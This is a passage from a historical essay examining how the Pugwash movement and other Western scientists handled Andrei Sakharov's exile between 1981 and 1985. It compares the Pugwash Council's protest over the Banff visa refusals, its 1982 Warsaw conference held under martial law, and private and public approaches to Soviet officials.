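Two other contributors came closer to Sakharov's concerns. Klaus Gottstein, a West German physicist, criticised the communist principle of "partiality", under which whatever the party leadership decided was right by definition. He warned that mistrust would persist as long as anyone used force to stop new ideas from spreading. Etienne Bauer of France asked in "Some Disrespectful Thoughts" whether the Brezhnev doctrine, that a socialist country must remain socialist, was a form of imperialism. He added that the idea of members speaking for themselves and not for a government was "not equally true for all the members". He nevertheless found small, secret meetings more effective than ever.

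Pugwash printed all this in a newsletter that went to its Soviet participants. The newsletter could therefore carry blunt criticism of the Soviet system, provided that an individual signed it. A signed article about Sakharov would have committed nobody else and would not have needed the consensus that Calogero was anxious to protect. It might still have caused trouble, because it would have attacked a particular decision by the Soviet leadership, whereas Gottstein and Bauer had attacked doctrines.

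### The visas for Banff

Three months after the symposium, Pugwash held its annual conference in Banff, Canada, with 133 participants from 40 countries. Shortly before it opened on 28 August 1981, the Canadian government refused visas to two Soviet invitees, Pavlichenko and Vladimir Ustinov, on security grounds. Ustinov, not to be confused with the Soviet defence minister of the same surname, was a historian of science and disarmament specialist who was new to Pugwash. But Canada did admit Georgi Arbatov, a member of the Central Committee, who addressed a public meeting in Calgary during the conference.

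Hodgkin and the Council first made "strenuous efforts" to have the decision reversed. When these failed, they debated at length whether to go ahead, sent the two men a cable of regret, and registered a public protest at the end of the official opening. The Pugwash newsletter of October 1981 printed the full text. The Council wrote that for thirty conferences host countries had given visas to everyone it had invited. It said that people with different opinions and backgrounds should be able to meet, called this "an essential principle of our Movement", and protested "most strongly" against the breach.

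A supplementary note named both men and gave their posts. Pavlichenko was on the staff of the Soviet Academy's Presidium and had taken part in the SALT II negotiations in Geneva. The Council had found him "very useful in our private and unofficial discussions over many years". It did not know what the security grounds were, but it refused to accept security as a valid reason for keeping anyone out and still hoped Canada would issue the visas.

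Kaplan went further in his editorial. He wrote that with more notice the Council "would very likely have decided to cancel the Conference", which was by then the policy of several international scientific organisations in such cases. The Council decided against "such a drastic step" because most participants had already reached Banff. Its statement did not include this account, but Kaplan had taken part in the discussions.

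Some members thought the protest too mild. In a letter in the January 1982 Pugwash newsletter, the Dutch group said that the Council should at least have cancelled the opening ceremony to show that the free exchange of thoughts was "more than just loose words". The group accused Pugwash of "bowing to expediency" and of having debased its name and credibility. The letter was about two Soviet visitors who had missed a conference, though Sakharov's supporters could have used the same language.

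### One standard or two

Pugwash had thus used almost every method that Western scientists had used for Orlov and Sakharov. Its leaders had approached a government privately, protested publicly, named the people concerned and considered calling off a meeting. They did this for two men whom Canada had kept out for a week, when Sakharov had already spent nineteen months in Gorky.

Pugwash could reply that access to its own meetings was its direct business. A forum that lets host governments exclude invitees soon loses control of its membership, and the first such refusal in thirty conferences was the moment to object. A protest might also have worked, because Canada had helped to pay for the conference and could have been embarrassed into changing its mind. Nobody expects a chess federation that complains about a player's visa to complain about every political prisoner as well. This reply justifies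 the protest at Banff and explains why the Council reacted more strongly there than it would to an injustice outside its meetings.

It does less to explain why the Council applied the principle only to its conferences. The Council had said that people who disagreed should be able to meet, which went beyond a right to attend Pugwash, and the terms of Sakharov's exile forbade him to meet or write to any foreigner. Its count of thirty conferences covered entry visas from host countries but left out scientists whose own governments would not let them travel, a problem that Calogero had raised in 1978. The Council also dismissed a security objection without knowing its basis, and the Moscow visa office had used the same kind of objection to keep Sakharov from collecting his Nobel Prize.

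The principle protected people whom Pugwash had invited, and in practice the Soviet Academy decided which Soviet scientists those were. The more control a government had over the list, the less likely it was to have to exclude anyone in a way Pugwash would notice. In his paper for the Rehovot symposium, Rotblat had proposed that the Council nominate participants directly where a national group was very small, perhaps a single member. He was not thinking of the Soviet group, but the Council could have invited Sakharov on the same basis. Sakharov could not have come, but his absence would then have been the kind of exclusion the Council protested against in Canada. The Soviet members might have left in response, a risk the Council did not run with the Canadians.

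In an editorial in the Pugwash newsletter of January 1981, Kaplan praised colleagues who gave up their time to drab organisational detail, quoting William Blake's line that whoever would do good to another "must do it in Minute Particulars". The Banff protest met Blake's standard rather well, since it gave names, posts and dates, but the Council's remarks on human rights at the same conference did not meet it.

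### Human rights, Iraq and Afghanistan

Those remarks came in the Council's main statement, under the heading of international security. The Council wrote that fully implementing the United Nations covenants on human rights and the relevant clauses of the Helsinki Final Act was "an important part of the process of enhancing international security". Its next sentence was "The right to survive is the overriding priority."

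The first of these sentences was an advance on 1978, when a Pugwash symposium in Poland had presented human rights as a result of détente. The Council now treated them as one of the causes of security, which was close to Sakharov's own view. But the sentence was still general and named no country or prisoner. The Council also wrote that in negotiations the principles of human rights "must be repeated", where it probably meant "respected".

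Sakharov, who also put the prevention of nuclear war first, would not have disagreed with the ranking in the second sentence. But the ranking matters only when speaking up for a prisoner makes war more likely. The Council did not say that this was true in any actual case, and it may not have intended the sentence as an excuse for silence, but a member who wanted an excuse could easily have used it as one.

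Elsewhere in the statement the Council condemned militarism, including military regimes that repressed "dissenting groups" to keep a ruling minority in power. That description fitted Chile but not the Soviet Union, where a civilian party did the same. Kaplan came closer to addressing Sakharov's case in his report to the conference. He welcomed the scientists "of East and West, North and South" who were opposing their governments' positions, "often at great personal cost". Many of his listeners must have thought of Sakharov, then exiled in Gorky, and perhaps he meant them to. Kaplan also praised peace campaigns that dealt "even-handedly" with East and West, as Sakharov wanted Pugwash to do.

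The Council could be specific when it chose. It ended the statement by deploring Israel's use of force against an Iraqi nuclear reactor that summer, "whatever Israel's perception of a threat to its security". Naming Israel risked offending active members, because Israelis had hosted Pugwash at Rehovot just before the attack and an Israeli, Shalheveth Freier, was on the Council.

This is a harder case for Pugwash's defenders than the visas, because the raid had not kept anyone from a meeting. They could say that an attack on a reactor concerned the spread of nuclear weapons, a central concern of Pugwash. The Council also called for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East and international control of nuclear facilities there. But it condemned the raid on much wider grounds, saying that it opposed "in general the use of military force" where peaceful solutions must be sought. Those grounds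 applied at least as well to Afghanistan, where Soviet troops had been fighting for twenty months. The Banff statement does not mention Afghanistan. The Council may have dealt with the war at Breukelen the year before, but the fighting had continued since then.

The Council did not usually name states. Its statement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, published in January 1980, noted that one country outside the treaty had tested a nuclear device and that a few others might already have the bomb. It named none of them, although everyone knew that the first was India. If the Council had kept to that practice at Banff, its silence about the Soviet Union would have looked like a general rule.

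The Council urged both superpowers to freeze their arsenals. It also reported a suggestion that the Soviet Union dismantle its SS-20 missiles if NATO gave up its new ones, along with the objection that this was unbalanced. It would therefore be unfair to say that the Council simply followed Moscow, but it evidently found Soviet weapons easier to discuss than Soviet conduct in Afghanistan and Gorky.

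The Council's membership helps explain the difference. Of the 23 members listed in January 1980, three came from the Soviet Union and three from its allies Poland, Bulgaria and East Germany. If the Council worked by consensus, as Calogero said, any of the six could have blocked a sentence about Sakharov. Israel had only one member, Freier, and the statement does not show whether he agreed to the sentence about the raid or his colleagues overrode him. In August 1981 the Council, of which Calogero was a member, produced the uneven record he had warned about in May.

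### "The Sakharov fast"

Pugwash continued its Geneva workshops on missiles and had held five by the end of 1981. The fifth, on 11 and 12 December, took place a few hundred metres from the building where American and Soviet diplomats had just begun official negotiations on the same weapons. Feld admitted in his account that the main conclusions were "very little different" from those of the first meetings almost two years earlier, because governments had not acted on them. Both sides were pressing on with their missiles.

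The talks did produce figures that outsiders could not easily have obtained. Simon Lunn, a British specialist, had prepared a table of nuclear forces in Europe, and the participants revised its numbers during the discussions. The newsletter's editor highlighted the result because "the Soviet figures are new". Sakharov had wanted each country to begin disarmament by declaring its forces, and a few Soviet participants had disclosed a little in these closed talks. Readers of the newsletter still could not independently check what they had said.

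In his January 1982 editorial, Kaplan mentioned in passing that participants had used closed sessions and individual conversations to "exchange views on sensitive issues outside the agenda". The three he listed were martial law in Poland, "the Sakharov fast" and Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights. Sakharov and Bonner went on hunger strike in November 1981 to get their daughter-in-law permission to leave the country, and the authorities gave way a few days before the workshop opened.

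The remark is good evidence that people at a Pugwash meeting talked about Sakharov, and that Kaplan was willing to let his Soviet readers know it. It also counts against the idea that Sakharov's name was unmentionable. But it is very weak evidence of a private approach on his behalf. Kaplan did not write who had spoken or what they had said, and people can exchange views with a Soviet official without asking him for anything. Conversations that began on 11 December also cannot have won a concession that the authorities had already made, although participants might have asked about the exile itself, which continued.

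The right people were at the workshop. Besides Markov, the Soviet participants included Vadim Zagladin, a member of the Central Committee, and Nikolai Fedorenko, a former ambassador to China and Japan. Pavlichenko, whom Switzerland had admitted four months after Canada refused, attended as an observer. Flora Lewis of the New York Times was also on the list. The Executive Committee met before and after the workshop, and its public statement dealt only with missiles and conventional forces.

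## The Warsaw conference of 1982 and Sakharov's second letter

Pugwash chose Warsaw for its 1982 conference before Poland came under martial law. Kaplan's editorial in the July 1981 Pugwash newsletter was titled "Through Banff to Warsaw". The Warsaw conference would review how Pugwash should organise itself, as a conference did every five years, and mark 25 years since the first meeting in Nova Scotia. In December 1981 the Polish authorities declared martial law to break Solidarity, the independent trade union, which by Sakharov's count involved ten million people.

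### Why the Council kept Warsaw

The Council took up the problem in Ajaccio, Corsica, in February 1982. Kaplan explained its reasoning that spring in a newsletter editorial, Pugwash's *Visible Fruits* (1982). Members had discussed "at great length" whether to meet in a country under martial law, and had concluded that it would be unwise to choose locations by the character of the regime. Pugwash existed to keep opposing sides talking, above all in a crisis. Kaplan wrote that meeting in a country did not mean condoning its government. If it did, many countries would be ineligible, because members' political views differed so much.

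Meeting in Warsaw was at least consistent with Pugwash's earlier choices. It had met in East Germany in 1976 and in Bulgaria in 1978, so it could hardly object to one-party rule in Poland. But the East German and Bulgarian regimes were decades old, and nobody had been waiting to see how foreigners would react to them. A conference in Warsaw eight months after the crackdown would bring the Polish authorities a large group of distinguished visitors at a time when such a visit would help them.

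The Council set conditions, and after the refusal of Soviet visas at Banff it wrote them down as general policy. It would hold a conference only if the host country's national Pugwash group assured it that every invitee would get a visa. Participants also had to be free to discuss "any topic of the Council's choice" and to talk to the press inside and outside the country. The Polish group gave the assurances, although it neither issued visas nor controlled the censors. The group was well placed to make its case because Maciej Nalecz of the Polish Academy of Sciences, who had been chairman of the Council in October 1980, was in Ajaccio for a symposium after the Council meeting.

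As at Banff, the Council looked after its own invitees, but it did not ask whether a Polish scientist who had supported Solidarity could attend the conference and speak.

Kaplan did not record who argued against Warsaw or whether the Council voted, but the length of the discussion suggests that members disagreed. The national groups said little in public. That spring the French group wrote to the newsletter to support the Dutch protest over Banff. It urged that in future a meeting should not open until invitees with visa trouble had arrived, and should "if necessary be cancelled". The group did not mention martial law, and the same issue carried no protest against meeting in Warsaw. Anyone who disliked the plan could have declined the invitation, since people attended as individuals.

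### Ninety-seven laureates

The conference, held from 26 to 31 August, issued a declaration, *The Dangers of Nuclear War* (1982), which 97 Nobel laureates also signed. The signers listed the arms treaties of the previous two decades, in which they said Pugwash and other scientists had "played a significant role", and warned that the danger had grown since. They wrote that nuclear disarmament was technically possible and that "all that is lacking is political will". They proposed starting with a freeze on existing arsenals and on the development of new weapons, and asked governments for an agreement to remove the risk of nuclear war.

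Fifty-one of the laureates were American, twenty were British and six were Soviet. All 97 are listed as winners of science prizes, which may be the only reason Sakharov, a peace laureate, is not on the list. He was a physicist, though, and Pugwash could easily have made an exception, but it would then very probably have lost the six Soviet signatures.

Several of the Americans had taken part in the boycotts. Paul Flory and Christian Anfinsen had been among the first to sign the FAS pledge for Sakharov. Nicolaas Bloembergen had cancelled his Soviet tour over Orlov, and Alfred Hershey had backed the call to stay away from the genetics congress in Moscow. Now they had signed the same warning about nuclear war as Nikolai Basov, who directed the institute where Sakharov was still formally employed. They evidently saw no contradiction between refusing to do science with the Soviet Union and joining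 Soviet scientists in such a warning. FAS had drawn the same distinction when it exempted Pugwash. But signing did not require them to go to Warsaw or meet anyone.

The declaration names no government as responsible for anything. The signers came closest to mentioning Afghanistan when they regretted the "endless chain of wars" among small nations and the spread of the superpowers' confrontation into the Third World. They did not mention Poland or human rights. A defender could say, probably correctly, that the subject was nuclear war and that a broader text would not have attracted signers from twelve countries.

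On 8 September the Polish ambassador, Bogumil Sujka, sent the declaration to the Committee on Disarmament, the body in Geneva where more than forty states negotiated on arms, and at his request the committee issued it as an official document. This helped Pugwash, because every delegation now had its appeal. It also helped Poland, which less than nine months after declaring martial law could present itself as host to some of the most admired scientists in the West. The declaration could do this without endorsing the Polish government, as long as it contained nothing awkward. Even one sentence about Polish prisoners would have forced the ambassador to decide whether to circulate it at all.

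### A bruising conference

Kaplan was less comfortable in private. On 24 September he wrote on Pugwash notepaper to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist in the Pugwash study group on chemical weapons. He told Meselson that Warsaw had been "a bruising but necessary affair".

Some of the damage came from Flora Lewis's article on the conference in the New York Times and the International Herald Tribune. Kaplan called it "malicious" and suspected that "personal pique" was partly to blame. Someone had apparently missed an appointment with her without explaining why. The Herald Tribune had printed Pugwash's reply, but the New York Times had not. Kaplan hoped that the Times still would, to repair some of the damage.

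Lewis had attended the Pugwash workshop in Austria in October 1980, on how the media could help to avert nuclear war, and the Geneva workshop of December 1981. She had therefore watched Soviet participants in person at least twice, so a broken appointment is a weak explanation for her hostility, though Kaplan offered it only as part of one. He did not repeat her criticisms in his letter or summarise the reply, so his calling the article "malicious" shows how much it hurt but not whether it was fair.

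Kaplan also expected trouble from his own side. He asked Meselson to join him at a lunch with the American Pugwash committee on 8 October because "in our present difficulties we (Bernie and I) need support". Bernie was presumably Bernard Feld. Some of the Americans must have needed persuading, but Kaplan did not write whether the difficulties concerned Warsaw, the newspapers or something else.

He also did not explain who had offended whom in Warsaw. If the participants quarrelled over Poland or Afghanistan in the closed sessions, their discussions were much livelier than the conference's declaration suggests. That would count in Pugwash's favour, since Sakharov's main complaint that year was that real argument with Soviet delegates was impossible.

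### The letter from Gorky

Sakharov wrote his second letter to Pugwash in 1982, seven years after the first. He meant it for an anniversary meeting in Canada, but nobody delivered it there, and it reached the West only months later, according to *Two Letters to the Pugwash*. There is no sign that anyone at the Warsaw conference had seen the letter, so it would be unfair to accuse the participants of ignoring it.

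Such delays were normal for anything Sakharov wrote in exile. The KGB repeatedly stole his manuscripts. His wife carried his papers to Moscow, and each time she left he did not know whether the authorities would let her come back. The Bukovsky Archive's *jan 1982 to dec 1983*, a catalogue of Soviet documents, lists a memorandum by Vitaly Fedorchuk, then head of the KGB, on a "new anti-Soviet declaration to the West" by Sakharov and the measures that had stopped it. The memorandum is dated 31 August 1982, the last day of the Warsaw conference. The declaration may have been the Pugwash letter, and an interception would explain why the letter arrived so late. But Sakharov wrote many appeals, and the catalogue does not identify this one.

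In the letter Sakharov linked the decline of détente to the growth of Soviet military power, the invasion of Afghanistan and the repression in Poland. He thought Pugwash could not deal with any of this on equal terms while the Soviet Union remained a closed society and sent "well-disciplined functionaries" as delegates. He asked Pugwash to apply the same standards to both superpowers, defend human rights and protect persecuted scientists.

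The Warsaw signers had given a different account of the same years. They listed the 1979 strategic arms treaty, SALT II, among the milestones of progress and did not mention that the United States had never ratified it. Sakharov, who supported the treaty, wrote elsewhere that the "fundamental reason" for its failure was that the invasion of Afghanistan and other events at the time had upset world equilibrium. If he was right, the war in Afghanistan had affected arms control, and a declaration on nuclear weapons had good reason to mention it.

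He made a similar point about Poland, writing that the demands of Solidarity's leaders threatened neither the basic principles of the Polish system nor Poland's neighbours. On that view, the government had crushed a peaceful movement without a security reason. The year before, Pugwash had deplored Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor regardless of any threat Israel perceived. By the same standard, it could have spoken out in Warsaw, where the Council had at least secured the right to discuss any topic it chose.

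Sakharov was a milder critic than some other dissidents. In *The Peace Movement and the USSR*, Vladimir Bukovsky (1982), who by then lived in the West, described the "struggle for peace" as a cornerstone of Soviet foreign policy since 1917. He pointed out that the new European peace movement had appeared first in the countries due to receive American missiles, and he did not believe this was a coincidence. His account, if applied to Pugwash, would be a reason to avoid Pugwash altogether. Sakharov thought that functionaries reduced the value of Pugwash, which implies that it had some, and he took the trouble to write to it twice.

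### What an independent delegate could add

Sakharov showed what he thought such discussions lacked when he joined one himself with *The Danger of Thermonuclear War* (1983), an open letter to the American physicist Sidney Drell. He described himself in it as one of the few people in the Soviet Union who took part in the debate independently. He agreed with Drell, as the Warsaw signers would have, that a large nuclear war would be collective suicide and that nuclear weapons made sense only for deterring a nuclear attack.

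For decades the West had relied on nuclear weapons to deter the large conventional armies of the Soviet Union and its allies. Sakharov thought the West should give up that threat, but that it would first have to match those armies, which would cost a lot of money. He wondered whether the press, the public and "our fellow scientists" would help Western politicians do this or hinder them, as they often did now. Western supporters of disarmament might not have welcomed this conclusion, and an official Soviet delegate would probably not have advised NATO countries to spend more on their forces.

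Sakharov spoke just as freely on technical questions. Drell and his student Kent Wisner had proposed measuring each side's strength by adding the number of its delivery vehicles to the number of warheads they could carry. By this formula, five missiles with one warhead each score ten, while one large missile with five warheads scores six. Sakharov approved, because five separate missiles have a tactical advantage over one. He also liked that the formula took missile size into account. He had criticised the first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, at the time for treating small American missiles and large Soviet ones alike, which favoured the Soviet Union.

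Sakharov also had doubts about a freeze. Drell thought the United States could accept one at existing numbers because it already had enough invulnerable weapons to destroy the Soviet Union. Sakharov found this reasoning "very strong and convincing", but believed it left out some of the realities of a contest between two systems. The Warsaw signers raised no such doubt, and they wanted a stricter freeze than Drell's that would also have stopped new technologies.

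Sakharov had lost access to secret work in 1968, and he took his figures on the two arsenals from United Nations experts, from Drell and from the Soviet news agency. He may have been no better informed than the functionaries, but he could judge which figures mattered, and he could draw on his own memories when discussing the effects of nuclear weapons. He recalled that before the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953, the authorities had evacuated tens of thousands of people from the area where fallout was possible, and that those from one settlement could not go home until the following spring.

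### Why secrecy weakens an agreement

In his Nobel lecture Sakharov had argued that nobody could check a closed country's declaration of its forces. In exile he added that in a democracy, politicians and the public examine each step in building a weapon as it passes through the budget, while Soviet leaders decided behind closed doors and the rest of the world found out afterward. Soviet leaders made decisions about war in the same way. Even if it can count the existing weapons, a country that signs a treaty with such a government gets little warning of new ones.

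The Pugwash group on chemical weapons independently reached a related conclusion. When 31 of its participants met in Geneva in March 1982, the United States had just announced that it would start producing a new generation of nerve gas weapons. Two participants reported in the Pugwash newsletter that several people at the workshop thought fear of a large Soviet stockpile was the main reason for the American programme, and that the Soviet Union's "continued reticence" had made that fear much worse. The group drew up seven pairs of matching steps for the two governments and thought two of the pairs would help most towards a treaty. In one, each side would declare its stocks and their locations, and in the other, each would freeze production and promise to come down to the other's level if that was lower.

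These proposals met Sakharov's demand for equal standards rather well. Both governments were to make the same disclosures, and some of the other steps were harder on Moscow, which was to halve its chemical defence troops and accept regular inspection while it destroyed its stocks. The group still hoped, as it had in 1978, to visit a chemical factory in a socialist country.

It was harder to be even-handed about accusations. The American government alleged that its enemies had used poison gas in Afghanistan, Laos and Kampuchea with Soviet complicity, which Moscow denied. Kaplan reported that most participants found the published evidence far too weak. Both governments had sent people they trusted, and the Americans included a colonel from the organisation of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and an official of the arms control agency. But the American side also included Meselson, a university scientist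 who could tell his own government that its evidence was poor, whereas no Soviet participant could safely have challenged Moscow's denial. The group may have been right about the evidence, but its discussion would still have tested the American case much harder than the Soviet one.

### Messages to power

The best reply to Sakharov is that a delegate who cannot speak freely can still be useful by listening and then telling people in power what he heard. Pugwash leaders had long said this in general terms, and a letter that Kaplan (1980) sent to Meselson shows one of them doing it.

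At the workshop in Austria in October 1980, Kaplan made two requests to Vadim Zagladin, a senior official in the international department of the Soviet party's Central Committee. The first concerned "the BW problem", meaning biological weapons. Anthrax had broken out in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and many Americans suspected a leak from an illegal weapons programme. Kaplan proposed that scientists meet to discuss the matter, preferably in Sverdlovsk, or otherwise in Moscow or Geneva. Zagladin asked, "under Pugwash?", and Kaplan said yes, if that was most convenient. The second request was for a high-level public statement that the Soviet Union had made no nerve gas for ten years and did not intend to make any. Kaplan gave him a newspaper cutting about the US Senate's vote to build a nerve gas plant, to show why the statement would be timely.

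Kaplan found Zagladin "pleasant, tough, with an open attentive ear". Zagladin worked for the Soviet leadership and had calmly taken a specific, embarrassing question from a Western scientist, so it would be hard to find a better channel. An independent physicist like Sakharov could have answered Kaplan more frankly but could not have taken the question to the Central Committee.

"Let's hope for some reaction," Kaplan ended. Seventeen months later the chemical weapons group was still complaining of Soviet reticence, so the second request had evidently not produced a satisfactory statement. The Sverdlovsk outbreak illustrates Sakharov's argument well. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet military had caused it. The Soviet Union had been breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, one of the treaties that Pugwash counted among its successes, and had hidden this from people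 who asked about it politely through an appropriate contact.

Kaplan claimed a better result in the spring of 1982. On 16 March Brezhnev announced a halt to the deployment of medium-range missiles and some unilateral reductions. The Pugwash workshops in Geneva had recommended both, and Zagladin had attended the latest of them in December. Kaplan admitted that he could not prove a connection, but said he had "good reason to believe that it was not mere coincidence", without giving the reason. The announcement suited the Soviet Union very well, because its SS-20 missiles were already in place and the new American ones were not, and NATO turned it down. Soviet delegates may well have passed the idea on, but Brezhnev did not need much persuading.

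Other participants were careful about such claims. Ruth Adams, who had been involved in Pugwash from the beginning and also attended the Austrian workshop, gave an interview in 1995 that appears as *Reflections 1957-2003*. When asked whether she remembered encounters that had influenced policy, she said that other people surely did, but that this was the wrong way to put the question.

The chemical weapons workshop provides stronger evidence that such delegates were worth meeting, since a functionary can be a good source on his government's position if he reports it accurately. Participants learned how close the two governments had come in their suspended negotiations. The Soviet side had accepted inspections on its territory in response to a specific suspicion, but not routine ones. The Americans wanted routine inspections while stocks were being destroyed, but would have accepted inspections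 only on suspicion for checking that factories were not making new weapons. Neither side would agree to compulsory inspections of suspected factories. The gap was narrower than most people supposed, and scientists who knew that could look for a compromise.

Some participants thought Soviet delegates did better than this. Fawcett told the Peace Calendar that people at Pugwash spoke freely and shared a great sense of common purpose. He could judge how open the conversation felt, but a Western participant could not easily tell what a Soviet colleague was holding back or would have to report when he got home.

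Sakharov's friends in Moscow accepted that well-placed Soviet scientists could reach the leadership, and wanted foreigners to use those connections. Their unofficial letter of January 1983 listed members of the Academy who could take up Sakharov's case with the government or the KGB. The list included the Academy's president, Aleksandrov, and four of its vice-presidents, among them Logunov, to whom Western physicists had already written about Orlov. It also included Basov, who had joined the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet in November 1982, about three months after Pugwash issued the declaration with his name on it. The declaration's organisers had therefore been in touch with one of the people best able to help.

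In August 1983 the KGB reported on a letter from Bruno Kreisky, the Austrian statesman, asking for Orlov's release. The catalogue of the Bukovsky Archive lists the decision as "no answer required". A Pugwash delegate who raised Orlov or Sakharov with Zagladin might have had no more success than Kreisky.

He would also have lost very little by trying. Zagladin had listened to a question about germ warfare, a far more dangerous subject for his government than Sakharov's exile, and he kept coming to Pugwash workshops afterwards. Kaplan's letter about their talk does not mention Sakharov, who had by then been in Gorky for almost nine months. But Kaplan was writing to Meselson about weapons, and may have left out other things he said that weekend.

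## The releases of 1986 and the dispute over what had helped

In November 1981 Sakharov and Bonner went on hunger strike to get an exit visa for Liza Alexeyeva, the fiancée of Bonner's son Alexei Semyonov. Semyonov had left for America in 1978, and she had hoped to follow him soon, but the authorities refused her a visa. They also kept her from sitting her final examinations and had her dismissed from her job, and KGB agents threatened to arrest her. She and Semyonov married by proxy in Montana in June 1981. Sakharov had written repeatedly to Brezhnev and the Academy's leaders about her, without result.

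The hunger strike began on 22 November, the day before Brezhnev was due to start a state visit to West Germany. Three days earlier, Andropov had told the Central Committee that the pretext was too contrived for the wider public to take seriously. His next report in the Stalin Digital Archive describes a Western campaign involving politicians, Nobel laureates and prominent scientists. On 4 December the KGB put the couple in separate hospitals, hoping that fear for each other would make them stop. After seventeen days without food, they received a promise that Alexeyeva could leave, and she flew to the United States on 19 December. Sakharov had a heart attack a week later.

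The declassified papers do not include the decision to grant Alexeyeva's visa. Publicity almost certainly contributed, because two years of letters had achieved nothing and the KGB was still arguing against the visa when the hunger strike began. But unusual circumstances also helped the scientists who protested. Sakharov, a Nobel laureate, might have died, and Brezhnev was visiting a government he wanted to impress. The Soviet government also gave up little, since Alexeyeva knew no secrets and Sakharov stayed in Gorky.

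Private contact may have helped too. Jeremy Stone wrote two years later, in the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Visit to Moscow Initiates Star Wars Dialogue* (1983), that FAS had played "an important quiet role" in settling the strike, but did not explain what it had done. Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy, told Stone that the Academy could have done nothing for Alexeyeva. That may have been an excuse, but if it was true, Western scientists who took such cases to their Soviet colleagues were asking people who had no power to decide them.

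Sakharov had already rejected one kind of quiet contact. In September 1980 KGB microphones recorded him refusing further visits from his colleagues at the Lebedev Institute, because "such controlled trips" could undermine the campaigns for him abroad. Two months later he told the Academy's president, Aleksandrov, that he was breaking off relations with Soviet scientific institutions. He badly wanted scientific company, but gave it up so that nobody could cite the visits as proof that he was living normally.

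### The FAS visit of 1983

FAS tried to combine protest with arms control talks. In 1980 the Soviet authorities refused Stone a visa to complain about Sakharov's treatment, and FAS responded by turning away Soviet embassy staff unless the ambassador asked it to receive them. In 1983 Soviet scientists sent an open letter to the West about missile defence, which President Reagan had just taken up in the plan known as Star Wars. FAS answered the letter and offered to send a delegation. It warned that the delegation would raise Sakharov's case, and the Academy invited the delegation anyway.

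Stone, Frank von Hippel, John Holdren and John Pike went that November. Holdren also chaired the American Pugwash committee. Their host was Velikhov, who led a new committee of Soviet scientists against nuclear war. Most of the talks took place in Tbilisi, the capital of Soviet Georgia.

The two sides agreed that a defence in space would work much better against the few missiles that survived a first strike than against a full attack, so building one would make striking first more tempting. The Soviet participants put the cost at $400 billion or more. Von Hippel told Soviet television that both groups believed no defence against nuclear weapons could be effective, that the superpowers' forces were roughly equal, and that it was a good time to stop the arms race.

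The Soviet participants had less to say about their own government. Their paper dealt only with "American" systems. When Pike asked exactly what the Soviet moratorium on anti-satellite weapons covered, Velikhov said this was "beyond the Academy" and promised to ask, but the Americans went home without an answer. This was a small example of what Sakharov had complained about to Pugwash.

Stone brought up Sakharov with Velikhov and Anatoly Gromyko, the foreign minister's son, in the last 25 minutes before a break. The Americans said Sakharov was being strangled intellectually and asked whether the authorities could at least move him nearer to Moscow or into the Academy's hospital. Gromyko walked out. Velikhov stayed and said there was a "real" problem of secrecy. Sergei Kapitza, a physicist and television presenter, later called the matter a "family affair" and Stone's interest arrogant. Another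 participant seemed to hold Stone responsible for the collapse of scientific exchanges, which suggests that the boycotts had at least annoyed people in Moscow.

On 26 November Stone spent two hours with Bonner at the American embassy. Bonner wanted Sakharov's supporters to press for his treatment in Moscow, his return to his country house outside the city, and his right to emigrate. She said that Nikolai Basov, the director of the Lebedev Institute, had told visiting Americans that Sakharov had never applied to enter the Academy's hospital. But Sakharov had written to Aleksandrov in January 1982 and sent three telegrams in May 1983, for which she had the postal receipts. A Western scientist who made a polite private inquiry could therefore get a false answer and have no way to check it without talking to Bonner.

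Bonner was angry that an NAS delegation had not met her for lunch in October 1982. She said an embassy official had told her that the Soviet side had threatened to break off its regular disarmament talks with the NAS if the delegation met her. Marvin Goldberger, who led the delegation, denied this. He said the delegation had never asked to see her and had not wanted to open the talks with a lunch at which she planned to hold a press conference. Bonner thought any such threat was a bluff, and asked whether the Soviet government would really give up disarmament talks "just because the group had dinner with Mrs. Bonner."

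She also thought that Western scientists should insist on Sakharov's presence at any disarmament talks in Moscow. Stone had tried this with Pugwash in 1975, when he wrote to its central committee, with Sakharov's permission, suggesting that it include Sakharov in meetings held in the Soviet Union. The head of the Soviet Pugwash group later told him, "in fatherly fashion", that the group had discussed the request and decided that if Sakharov attended, none of them would.

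The Soviet group's threat to stay away is the best evidence that the leaders of Pugwash had something to fear, since a forum without Soviet participants would have been pointless. But the threat was about giving Sakharov a seat. It does not follow that the group would have left over a private question or even a single sentence in public, and nobody at Pugwash seems to have tested whether it would.

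FAS did test how much protest its hosts would accept, and it lost nothing. The visit led to a joint conference on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, contacts on energy conservation and a trip to Washington by Velikhov. Holdren had come to Moscow in a delegation that openly complained about Sakharov, but the Soviet side still worked with him during the visit to arrange a Pugwash conference on a nuclear freeze.

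Other visitors had less freedom. Early that month, the Soviet Academy had expelled Norman Zabusky, a mathematical physicist from Pittsburgh, shortly before he was to lecture to the refuseniks' seminar. According to Physics Today's *Soviets expel Zabusky before lecture to 'refusenik' scientists* (1984), this had never happened in 25 years of exchanges between the two academies. The seminar's earlier host, Viktor Brailovsky, had received five years of internal exile after a day-and-a-half trial. FAS was probably safer because it had announced its intentions and because, like Pugwash, it had something Moscow wanted, in this case potential American allies for Velikhov against Star Wars.

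The visit brought Sakharov no visible benefit. In May 1984 he began another hunger strike, this time to get Bonner medical treatment abroad, and hospital staff force-fed him. In June President Mitterrand of France spoke up for him in Moscow, despite Soviet warnings. Politburo members had agreed beforehand to give a "calm, but firm" answer. In August a court in Gorky sentenced Bonner to five years' exile for slandering the Soviet system.

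### The physicians' prize

International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War faced the same complaint as Pugwash when it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. The American cardiologist Bernard Lown and his Soviet colleague Yevgeny Chazov had founded it five years earlier. Chazov had signed a letter against Sakharov during the 1973 press campaign, and critics were appalled that he would share in a prize that the Soviet government had prevented Sakharov from collecting.

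The group's policy was to speak only about nuclear war, the one subject on which doctors from both sides could agree and had special authority. This is a respectable reason for silence if an organisation applies it to every other subject. Pugwash could not rely on it so easily, because its Council had condemned an Israeli air raid and protested about two Canadian visas. The policy also did not fully answer the objection to Chazov, because he had joined in the attack on Sakharov.

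The FAS visit suggests that the physicians could have said more without losing their Soviet partners, but the comparison is imperfect. FAS was an American organisation and could survive a quarrel with Moscow, while the physicians' group and Pugwash both had Soviet members whose government could order them to leave.

### How the three men came out

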